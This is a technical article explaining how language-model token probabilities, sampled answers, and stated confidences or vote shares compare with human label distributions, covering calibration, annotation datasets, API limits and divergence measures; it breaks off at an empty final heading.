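# LLM confidence scores and soft labels as substitutes for human label probabilities

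## Human label distributions and the model numbers offered in their place

Much of machine learning and quantitative social science relies on labels, the categories that people assign to items, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. People often disagree about which label fits, and many statistical methods take as input the probability that a human would choose each label for a given item. The direct way to estimate these probabilities is to have dozens of people label every item and count their votes. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have started asking a large language model (a system that learns to predict text, like the one behind ChatGPT) for the probabilities instead. Whether the model's numbers can replace the human probabilities depends first on which human probabilities we mean.

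Suppose 100 annotators label a comment, and 60 say it is toxic while 40 say it is not. At least three different probabilities could describe this comment, and they are easy to mix up.

The share of annotators who say yes is 0.60, which is an estimate of the share in the wider population they come from. With 100 votes, the population share could easily lie between 0.50 and 0.70.

The share of annotators who choose a label does not measure how confident each annotator is. A 60/40 vote can come from annotators who are all sure but disagree, or from annotators who are all unsure. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give an extreme case in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, in which every annotator is 51% sure that an image shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another. They all vote for the first, so its share is 100% even though nobody was confident.

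Another quantity is the chance that a model's answer matches the majority label, the label most annotators chose. Here the majority label is "yes", so this chance is 1 for a model that answers "yes".

A model that answers "yes" with 100% confidence on this comment and every other comment with the same vote scores perfectly against the majority label, because it is always right. As an estimate of how annotators vote, however, its answer is off by 40 points. A model that outputs 60% matches the vote share exactly but looks badly underconfident when scored against the majority label, since it too is right every time. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed the same problem on real data. They used a dataset with 100 votes per item and built an "oracle" that outputs the observed vote shares. On a standard calibration-error score, where zero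 is perfect, the oracle got 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary text classifier that missed the majority label on about a quarter of the items.

### Soft labels, posteriors and calibration

A hard label puts all the probability on one category. A soft label is a set of probabilities over the categories for one item. De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, point out that soft labels can come from several annotators' votes, from one annotator's stated confidence, or from a prediction model, so the term alone does not tell you which of the quantities above you are holding. The most common kind is the vote share. If $M$ annotators label item $x$ and annotator $m$ chooses $y^m$, the soft label for category $k$ is

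$$\hat{\pi}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[y^m = k],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the comment above the soft label is (0.6, 0.4) and the hard label is (1, 0). The quantity that $\hat{\pi}(x)$ estimates, the shares in a stated population of annotators, is the human label distribution.

The class posterior $P(Y = k \mid X = x)$ is the probability of label $k$ given the item, and its value depends on what $Y$ is. If $Y$ is the answer of a randomly chosen annotator, the posterior is the human label distribution, and for our comment it is about 0.6. If $Y$ is the majority label of those 100 votes, the posterior is 1. If $Y$ is a fact about the world, such as whether a patient has cancer, the votes of a hundred doctors are only evidence about $Y$, and the posterior need not equal their vote share.

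Calibration is a property of a predictor over many items. In the definition that Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use for yes/no labels, a predictor $p$ is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p(X) = v) = v.$$

Calibration requires, for example, that 60% of the answers be "yes" among all the comments that get a score of 0.6. This is a much weaker requirement than matching the posterior, because it conditions only on the score, while the posterior conditions on the item. Suppose annotators say "yes" 30% of the time across a collection of comments, and a predictor outputs 0.3 for every comment. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the answers for its only score are "yes". Yet it gives the same score to our 60/40 comment and to a comment nobody finds toxic. Gopalan and Hu use this base-rate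 predictor to show that calibration does not guarantee usefulness, and the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) use it to separate calibration from informativeness.

A predictor whose scores vary sensibly can still hide large errors, which is a more realistic worry than a predictor that gives the same number every time. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, and 60% of them do have it. But the group may consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do, so the errors cancel when averaged over the whole group.

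Their framework puts a size on this. Let $S$ be the score, $Q$ the true posterior of each item, and $C$ the average of $Q$ among items with the same score. For squared error the expected loss splits into

$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

In the cancer example, the total of 0.24 consists of a calibration term of 0, an irreducible term of 0.08, and a grouping loss of 0.16, which a calibration check cannot detect. Good accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy but gives the wrong probability for every item. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same decomposition to the confidence scores of language models.

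Calibration is enough for some purposes. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines it more broadly, as the requirement that the predictions over a set of events add up to the number of events that occur. Someone can therefore add up calibrated scores to estimate how many "yes" answers 10,000 comments would draw, and the base-rate predictor works as well as any other for this. But picking out the contested comments, or estimating the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, requires the right probability for each item.

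One label per item is not enough to estimate $Q$, but many votes per item give a rough estimate if $Y$ is a random annotator's answer. Researchers therefore test model numbers mainly on datasets with repeated votes.

### How disagreement became data

For a long time, dataset builders usually recorded a 60/40 vote as "yes" and discarded the rest. Two datasets did a lot to change that.

The first is CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) argue in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that, for a classifier to do well on new images, training should aim to reduce its loss averaged over the labels those images could get, weighted by $p(y \mid x)$. Training on the most popular label is optimal only if $p(y \mid x)$ is zero for every other category. For photographs, the only practical source for $p(y \mid x)$ is people, so they collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571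 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The judgments covered the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories such as frog, ship and truck. Each worker sorted 200 images, with an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check, and each image received about 51 votes. They chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. A good deal of the disagreement therefore comes from blur, and there is usually still a correct answer about what was photographed.

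Human label distributions are harder to find for language tasks. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither, given a short context. They collected 100 new votes on each of 3,113 items from two existing datasets, choosing items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. They added 1,532 items from a related task in which people pick the more plausible of two explanations. In one inference item, the context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and the statement is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty workers labeled the statement definitely correct and 50 chose neither. The majority label among the 100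 votes differed from the original five annotators' majority on about a quarter of the items from one inference dataset and nearly a third from the other.

Nie and colleagues took several steps to limit disagreement caused by careless labeling. They first assembled a pool of items on which more than 95% of 50 workers agreed. New workers had to label five of these correctly before starting (about 40% failed on the inference task) and then complete a training round. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check, and workers whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% lost access. When 100 different workers labeled a sample of the items, their votes were close to the original ones. The split differed from item to item, and carelessness alone would be unlikely to reproduce those differences.

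The instructions required workers to choose the best category even when they felt uncertain, so a ChaosNLI distribution shows the share of best guesses for each label and does not record how uncertain each worker was. The guesses come from Mechanical Turk workers who agree with other workers on easy items. Some noise remains after this screening. Average accuracy on the easy items levelled off at around 92%, which suggests that a minority of a few votes in 100 could be slips. Slips could therefore explain a 93/7 split, but they are far too rare to explain a 60/40 split.

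Based on the reported pay, CIFAR-10H cost a little under $4,000 in wages. ChaosNLI paid workers up to 50 cents for every ten items they labeled, which comes to as much as $5 for the 100 votes on each item and $23,000 in total. Collecting the ChaosNLI labels took about a month.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the now common term "human label variation". She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. She distinguishes variation from error, such as an attention slip, and sorts earlier methods into those that resolve variation (by majority vote, or by dropping contested items) and those that learn from it. She says that telling variation from error on a particular item is still an open problem. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*,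 go further and argue that on ambiguous data the annotation distribution "itself is the ground truth". That is reasonable for a question like whether a comment is rude, where the truth is little more than what people think, but it is a stretch for a blurry photograph of a frog, which shows a frog however people label it. For any item, it also makes the truth depend on which annotators were recruited.

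### Two readings of one probability

A classifier outputs one set of probabilities per item, and researchers read it in two ways. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, were the ones to spell this out. On the model-error reading, the top probability tells you how likely the model's answer is to be correct. The test is whether, among all answers given with probability $q$, a fraction $q$ turn out right:

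$$P(Y = \hat{y}(X) \mid \text{top probability} = q) = q.$$

On the human-variation reading, the probabilities tell you how people would vote. The test applies to each item separately and to every label $k$:

$$P(Y = k \mid X = x) = f_k(x),$$

with $f_k(x)$ the model's probability for label $k$. Plenty of papers explain calibration in words that fit both. They state that an event with 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, and leave open whether the "event" is a person choosing a label or a model getting the answer right.

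Baan and colleagues think human label variation and a model's risk of error are both worth representing, but not in the same distribution. If a model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, people could be evenly split or the model could be uncertain. They also argue that the usual training procedure fits one function from items to label probabilities without representing uncertainty about whether that function is right, so the probabilities need not track the model's own errors. The probabilities can track variation in the labels, but only if the training data contain it, and most datasets record a single label per item. They recommend using the predictive distribution to represent human variation and estimating the risk of error separately, for instance with a component that learns to predict mistakes or with several models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty.

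They concede that a number may be useful for a purpose nobody designed it for, so a model's confidence could stand in for vote shares if it happened to follow them. But the 60/40 comment shows that the conflict is partly arithmetic. If $Y$ is the majority label, its ideal score is 1 under the model-error reading and 0.6 under the human-variation reading. No single number satisfies both, and adjusting a model to do better on one can make it worse on the other.

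Baan and colleagues point out that the human-variation reading has problems too. Few datasets have enough good annotations per item, nobody is sure how many are enough, and a single distribution can blend subgroups into an average that represents none of them.

### Asking people for probabilities

Collins and colleagues asked people directly for the uncertainty that votes discard. Their 248 participants labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mostly ones on which the CIFAR-10H workers had disagreed. For each image, a participant gave the most probable label and its probability, optionally a second label and its probability, and any labels the image was definitely not. If someone answered "truck, 70" and "automobile, 20", the researchers spread the remaining 10 points across the labels not ruled out. Averaging about six such answers per image gave soft labels that resembled those from 51 votes, but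 the two sets matched only loosely in how uncertain they were about each image. The correlation between their entropies (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) was about 0.6.

The method needs six people per image instead of 51, about an eighth as many, but it takes about twice as much annotator time. A full answer took a median of 32 seconds and a vote took 1.8 seconds, so six full answers take about 192 seconds per image, while 51 votes take about 92. The method makes most sense where annotators are scarce, as with medical specialists.

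It is also not quite clear what the answers measure. The instructions asked participants to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond, which earlier research had found to make answers more representative. That wording mixes a person's own belief with a guess about other people's votes, and the 51/49 example shows how far apart those can be. People may also mean different things by "50%", and de Vries and Thierens model four kinds of miscalibration that psychologists have documented in human probability judgments. Researchers who ask a language model for a number must likewise choose between asking how sure it is and asking how many people would agree.

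### Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. It builds the probability of a sequence one token at a time, as $\rho(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i \rho(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$, so an answer $y$ after a prompt $x$ has probability $\rho(y \mid x) = \rho(xy)/\rho(x)$, in the notation of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model may respond to a question about the capital of Italy with more quiz questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides later training into three kinds. Instruction tuning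 has the model imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training has people compare answers and makes the preferred kind more likely. The third kind, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a final stage called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", has the model attempt problems and rewards it when a program confirms that the result, such as a sum, is right. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open model that went through pretraining and then all three kinds of later training in order. Of roughly 56 days of training, about 47 went into the base model and nine into everything after it.

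None of these training stages directly teaches a model to match vote shares. The text that a base model imitates contains many arguments about whether comments are rude, but very few counts of how many people found them rude. In preference training, if 60% of raters prefer "yes", a model gets the most reward by always answering "yes". Checkable problems have one right answer, and a model gets no reward for putting 40% probability on another. A model may still have learned a good deal about how opinions divide, since many texts discuss this, but its training doesn't ensure that the probability it puts on "yes" will be near 0.6.

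## Getting a probability out of a language model

A researcher can get a model's probability for the comment that 60 of 100 annotators called toxic in three ways. They can ask whether the comment is toxic and read the probability the model assigns to the word "yes", ask many times and calculate the share of "yes" answers, or ask the model to write a number. In the worked example below, which uses invented model outputs, these methods give values from 0.64 to 0.95 for this comment.

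### Token probabilities

The prompt contains the comment and the question "Is this comment toxic? Answer yes or no." Suppose the model's probabilities for the next token are 0.66 for "Yes", 0.10 for "yes", 0.12 for "No" and 0.02 for "no". The remaining 0.10 goes to tokens such as "This", which would open a longer reply. To get a soft label, the researcher adds up the spellings of each label and divides by the total over all labels:

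$$q_k(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \in V_k} \rho(t \mid x)}{\sum_j \sum_{t \in V_j} \rho(t \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the comment in it and $V_k$ is the set of tokens that name label $k$. Here "yes" gets 0.76/0.90, or about 0.84.

The probability of a label longer than one token, such as "very negative", is the product of its token probabilities, so longer labels tend to score lower. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to take the $T$-th root of the product for a label of $T$ tokens. If two tokens have probabilities 0.3 and 0.9, the product is 0.27 and its square root is 0.52, nearly twice as high. Having the model answer with a letter, such as A, B or C, avoids the problem, though models can favor a particular letter or position.

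The method takes one short request per item and requires an interface that returns token probabilities. These interfaces often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so the probability of a label that isn't among them is unavailable.

The 0.84 is the probability that this model writes "yes" after this prompt. Researchers use it to estimate the vote share or the chance of matching the majority label, but by definition it is neither of these, nor is it an annotator's confidence. Only a comparison with human votes can show whether it estimates either one well.

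### Repeated sampling

Without token probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question $n$ times and count. If $a_i$ is the $i$-th answer, the estimate is

$$\hat{q}_k(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_i = k].$$

If the model answers "yes" 17 times out of 20, the comment gets a probability of 0.85. The standard error is about 0.08, so another 20 answers could easily give 0.75. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. This method works with any interface that returns text, but the compute it needs grows in proportion to $n$, the number of answers.

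The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that divides the model's log-scores before the model draws a token. At a temperature of 1, the model draws from its own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely. At 0.7, the probability of 0.84 above would become about 0.92, and at zero the model would give practically the same answer every time.

If the model answers at once and the temperature is 1, the count converges on the token probability, which makes repeated sampling an expensive way to measure the same thing. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning $r$ before the answer $a$, however, and then the two methods come apart:

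$$\rho(a \mid x) = \sum_r \rho(r \mid x)\,\rho(a \mid x, r).$$

A token probability read after one chain of reasoning $r$ is only $\rho(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given that chain. If the chain ends with "so this comment is toxic", the probability of "yes" will be close to 1, even if a third of the other possible chains would have ended in "no". Repeated sampling averages over the chains.

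In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) define the self-consistency of an answer as the probability that an independent second answer agrees with it. This is not the probability that the answer is correct, although the two tended to rise together in their experiments. To avoid sampling many answers per question, they ask each question in a calibration set just twice and record whether the answers agree. One agreement reveals little about a single question, but the average agreement among questions with the same score (a token probability, say) estimates their average self-consistency. An isotonic regression, which is the best-fitting non-decreasing map, then converts the score into predicted self-consistency, so each new question needs only one answer. Self-consistency measures how often the model agrees with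 itself, so 20 answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from 20 people unless they vary as people's answers do.

### Asking the model for a number

The wording of the request matters most when the model writes the number itself. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) ask for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, and explain in the prompt that "the confidence indicates how likely you think your answer is true". If the model answers a yes/no question with "yes, 95%", then "yes" gets the stated confidence $c = 0.95$ and "no" gets $1 - c = 0.05$. With more than two labels, the researcher needs a rule for dividing the remaining probability among the other labels, or can ask for the model's two or three best guesses with a probability for each.

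A request for a stated share could be "Out of 100 adults in the United States, how many would call this comment toxic, and how many would not?" If the model writes $s_k$ for label $k$, the soft label is

$$\hat{\pi}^{\text{stated}}_k(x) = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j},$$

where the division corrects for numbers that do not add up to 100. Suppose the model writes 65 and 35, which gives 0.65.

The answers 95 and 65 are consistent with each other. If "true" means "matches the majority label", each is five points off its own target (100 and 60). But the stated confidence of 95 is 35 points off if it is used as a vote share. This mistake is easy to miss in a trial run on clear-cut comments. If 98 of 100 people call a comment toxic, the ideal answers are 100 and 98, so a researcher won't notice that the prompt elicits the wrong quantity.

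"True" is also vague for matters of opinion. It could mean the majority view, a website's moderation rules or something else. The share question removes most of this ambiguity by naming the population and the label. Neither question covers how sure a typical annotator would feel, which Collins and colleagues tried to learn from people. A researcher who needs that has to ask for it separately.

Both kinds of request need only text output and use a few extra tokens. In researchers' comparisons, stated shares have come closer to human votes than repeated sampling has.

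### Pooling several models

A researcher can also put the same request to $J$ different models and average the results, with weights $w_j$ that add up to 1:

$$q_k^{\text{pool}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, q_k^{(j)}(x).$$

The meaning of an average across models depends on whether the models give estimated shares or single answers. If five models estimate the vote share at 65, 70, 50, 60 and 75 percent, their equal-weight average of 64 percent is also an estimate of the vote share. If four of the five answer "yes" and one answers "no", the average is 80 percent, which is the share of models that answered "yes". It would estimate the share of people who answer "yes" only if models differed from one another in the way that people do.

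Averaging the outputs of several models reduces the errors that they do not share. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average error of $J$ models has variance $\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\right)$. With $r = 0.6$, averaging five models reduces the typical error by only about 18%, and adding more models could never reduce it by more than 23%. Models trained on much of the same text probably share many errors.

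The table shows the numbers for the 60/40 comment. Except for stated share, its compute figures for single models come from Merdjanovska and colleagues' token counts for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. These counts are relative to asking for the label alone.

| Method | Number for "toxic" | What it estimates | Relative cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.84 | Chance that the model writes "yes" | 1.0 | Token probabilities |
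| Repeated sampling | 0.85 | The same chance, averaged over any reasoning | 4.0 for four answers | Text |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | Chance that the answer matches the majority label | 1.7 | Text |
| Stated share | 0.65 | Vote share | Close to stated confidence | Text |
| Pooled stated shares | 0.64 | Vote share | Sum over the models | Text from several models |

### Why written numbers are coarse

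Models that write out a confidence tend to reuse the same few numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on the 872 test sentences of SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences to label positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%), and more than half of its answers came with exactly 95%. They found the same pattern on three other datasets (finer-grained sentiment, question topics and the relevance of products to a search) and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen's stated confidences and 96% of Claude's. Letting the models reason first made little difference, and a scale from 0 to 9 made the confidences even more concentrated.

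For estimating vote shares, the lowest of those values is as much of a problem as the gaps between them, because a model that never writes less than 60% on a two-way choice will be at least ten points off on every evenly split item.

Merdjanovska and colleagues considered a different use, where a system discards its least confident answers to be more accurate on the rest. On SST-2, discarding 23.6% of Qwen's answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available cutoff discarded 39.7% and left 98.7%. No cutoff was possible between these two because all the answers in that range had the same stated confidence. Someone who wanted 98% accuracy therefore had to discard an extra 16% of the data.

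This coarseness can also distort comparisons between methods. A common summary score is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers discarded. Many researchers connect the points on this curve with straight lines, which gives a method credit for cutoffs that it cannot offer. A stepwise curve gives no such credit. Averaged over the four datasets, the choice reordered all five methods for Qwen3-32B:

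| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1 → 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2 → 4 |
| Stated confidence for two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3 → 2 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4 → 1 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5 → 3 |

Repeated sampling fell from first to last in the ranking. With four sampled answers to a yes/no question, the most common answer can only have a frequency of 50, 75 or 100%, so a great many items tie. Token probabilities hardly ever tie, and their score did not change.

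Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the token probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it also had some probability of starting with an 8 or a 6, and the usual method throws this information away. They replace the written number with an average over the possible digits:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,\bigl[10\,P(D_1 = d) + P(D_2 = d)\bigr],$$

with $D_1$ for the tens digit and $D_2$ for the units digit. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.70, 8 with 0.25 and 6 with 0.05, which contributes 86. After the 9, suppose the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8, 8 with 0.1 and 0 with 0.1, which contributes 4.8. The confidence becomes 90.8 instead of 95.

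The formula treats the two digits as independent, but a model chooses the units digit after seeing the tens digit. An exact average would also need the units-digit probabilities after an 8 and after a 6, but an interface normally returns only those that follow the tens digit the model wrote. The resulting error is usually small because the tens digit affects the average much more, and in this example it is at most 1.5 points. The method requires the model to use a separate token for each digit, and the formula as written covers only two-digit numbers.

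With this weighting, the number of distinct values per dataset rose from at most 12 to at least 630. On SST-2, reaching 98% accuracy required discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, about the same as averaging four stated confidences, with a quarter of the computation. The average calibration error hardly changed, falling from 0.235 to 0.234, while asking for two best guesses gave 0.202. So the weighting restores resolution but leaves most of the overconfidence. The same arithmetic would work on a stated share, though Merdjanovska and colleagues applied it only to stated confidence.

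Their results with reasoning also fit the sum over chains above. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Qwen's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.623 when the model answered directly and 0.529 when it reasoned first, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Which interfaces withhold token probabilities

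Several leading companies no longer return token probabilities for their strongest models, or never did. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the token probability and temperature settings from any request in which the model reasons. Developers cannot turn off reasoning for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so these models support neither setting. They can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and then use both settings.

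Google announced token probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer models did not. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return them. Another forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes requests that had worked until that day but began returning an error.

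Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token-probability settings as ignored and the matching response field as always empty. Merdjanovska and colleagues also could not get token probabilities for Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

Without token probabilities, a researcher cannot normalize over the label options or weight the digits of a written number. Stated confidence, stated shares and repeated sampling still work, but repeated sampling becomes harder to control. The Anthropic interface returns only one answer per request. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting. If outside researchers cannot set the temperature to 1, they cannot tell how far the sampled frequencies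 differ from the model's own probabilities.

Open models do not have these restrictions, because researchers can run them on their own machines and read every token probability. However, the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones.

### The same answer under different prompts

Even with full access, an answer's token probability depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured this effect across all 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. Each model wrote an answer and a stated confidence in a single reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness verdict fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. That text was either the bare question or the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and the probability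 that it was correct.

The average token score of the same answers rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. The average was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The token scores also ranked the answers differently, and their AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The AUROC of the stated confidences stayed at 0.70, so which method looked better depended on the prompt used for the token scores.

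Calibration comparisons were just as sensitive to the prompt. With the bare question, the calibration errors of the two methods differed by 0.304 on average, and switching to the original prompt changed this difference by 0.287. In eight of the 20 combinations, the switch changed which method was better calibrated, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large.

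The instruction caused most of the change. Telling the model to give only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to eliminate the 0.15 lead in AUROC that stated confidence had after the plain question. This is probably because chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the model has the right answer.

For a fair comparison, the stated confidence, the token score and the verdict must all refer to the same answer to the same question. When Kim and Kang scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the average token score with the original prompt dropped from 0.73 to 0.27. They also recommend fixing and reporting the complete prompt (including the formatting that marks whose turn it is), the position where the answer starts, the method for combining several tokens, and the rule for judging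 correctness. Requiring an exact match with the reference changed the calibration comparison by 0.181 after the bare question but by only 0.005 after the original prompt. The choice of formula for calibration error had the least effect.

These experiments tested whether answers were correct, mostly with free-text questions, and none involved human vote shares. Labeling is closer to multiple choice, which Kim and Kang tried on two of the datasets. In those tests, the calibration comparison shifted by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it shifted by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. Someone with a fixed list of labels will probably see smaller shifts, but would still need to check the model they use.

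Stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked only for the probability that it was right, correct answers received a probability just 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong ones. Rewriting a correct answer in its more standard form raised its probability by 0.114. If a model is asked for the probability of each label separately, a small change in a label's name could therefore affect the result more than whether the label fits.

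### Choosing a method

To estimate vote shares, the natural starting point is to ask the model what share of people would choose each label. This gets at the right quantity directly, costs little and works with every interface. The prompt should name the population and list all the labels. The shares a model states are coarse, but if the interface returns token probabilities, weighting the possible digits by those probabilities should help.

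Stated confidence is better for finding answers that are likely to be wrong, because the prompt is about correctness. Digit weighting gives finer cutoffs when token probabilities are available. When they are not, averaging several stated confidences has a similar effect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging four raised the stepwise area from 0.771 to 0.790, at roughly four times the cost of asking once.

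Token probabilities best suit large collections that an open model labels without reasoning. They cost the least and give almost every item a different score. They are also a good input for a later correction with human labels, because that correction depends more on scores that distinguish between items than on scores that are already accurate. The correction has to be fitted with the same prompt as the final run, since Kim and Kang found that a calibration map fitted under one prompt did not transfer to another.

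Repeated sampling is mainly worth the extra model calls when the model reasons before answering and the researcher wants to know how often the reasoning leads to each label. Four answers are far too few to estimate a vote share, since they can only produce multiples of 25%. Pooling is worth trying when several models are already in use and make different errors, which the researcher can check on a small set of items with human votes.

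## Measuring how closely model and human distributions agree

Comparing a model's probabilities with human votes requires a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Baan and colleagues point out that the field has no standard protocol for this comparison, and list total variation, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and entropy as the measures researchers use. Each penalizes different mistakes, and noise in the human votes distorts them all.

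### Distances between two distributions

Let $\pi_k$ be the share of people who choose label $k$ and $q_k$ the model's probability for it. The simplest measure is total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\pi_k - q_k|,$$

which is the amount of probability that would have to move between labels to turn one distribution into the other. For the comment that 60 of 100 annotators called toxic, a stated share of 65% is off by 0.05 and the token probability of 0.84 by 0.24. Some papers omit the factor of one half, which gives the Manhattan distance and doubles every figure. Others report the mean absolute difference in shares, which divides the sum by the number of labels. With two labels this equals total variation, but with ten labels it is only a fifth as large.

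Total variation treats all five-point errors alike. Moving from 50% to 55% costs the same as moving from 5% to 0%, although the second error denies that a minority view exists. Kullback-Leibler divergence is much harsher on the second kind of error:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_k \pi_k \log\frac{\pi_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$ between the human distribution $\pi$ and the model distribution $q$ is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that anyone chose, so one such item makes the average over thousands of items infinite. Researchers often add a small constant to every probability to prevent this, but the average then depends on the constant. Swapping $\pi$ and $q$ also changes the result.

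Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint $m = (\pi + q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. Some papers report the divergence and others its square root, which behaves like an ordinary distance. The two are easy to mix up. The `jensenshannon` function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root. The table gives every version for the 60/40 comment.

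| Probability of "toxic" | TV | KL, natural log | JS, natural log | JS, base 2 | Root of JS, natural log | Root of JS, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (stated share) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| 0.84 (token probability) | 0.24 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.053 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| 0.95 (stated confidence) | 0.35 | 0.556 | 0.097 | 0.141 | 0.312 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 (majority label) | 0.40 | infinite | 0.164 | 0.236 | 0.405 | 0.486 |
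| 0.50 (uniform) | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.085 |

A paper could report the token probability's divergence as 0.037, 0.053, 0.191 or 0.230, depending on the base of the logarithm and whether it takes the square root. Figures from two papers are therefore not comparable unless both state these choices. A reader can convert between logarithm bases by multiplying by a constant, but can't recover the average divergence from an average of square roots without the figures for each item.

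### Spread, ranking and ordered ratings

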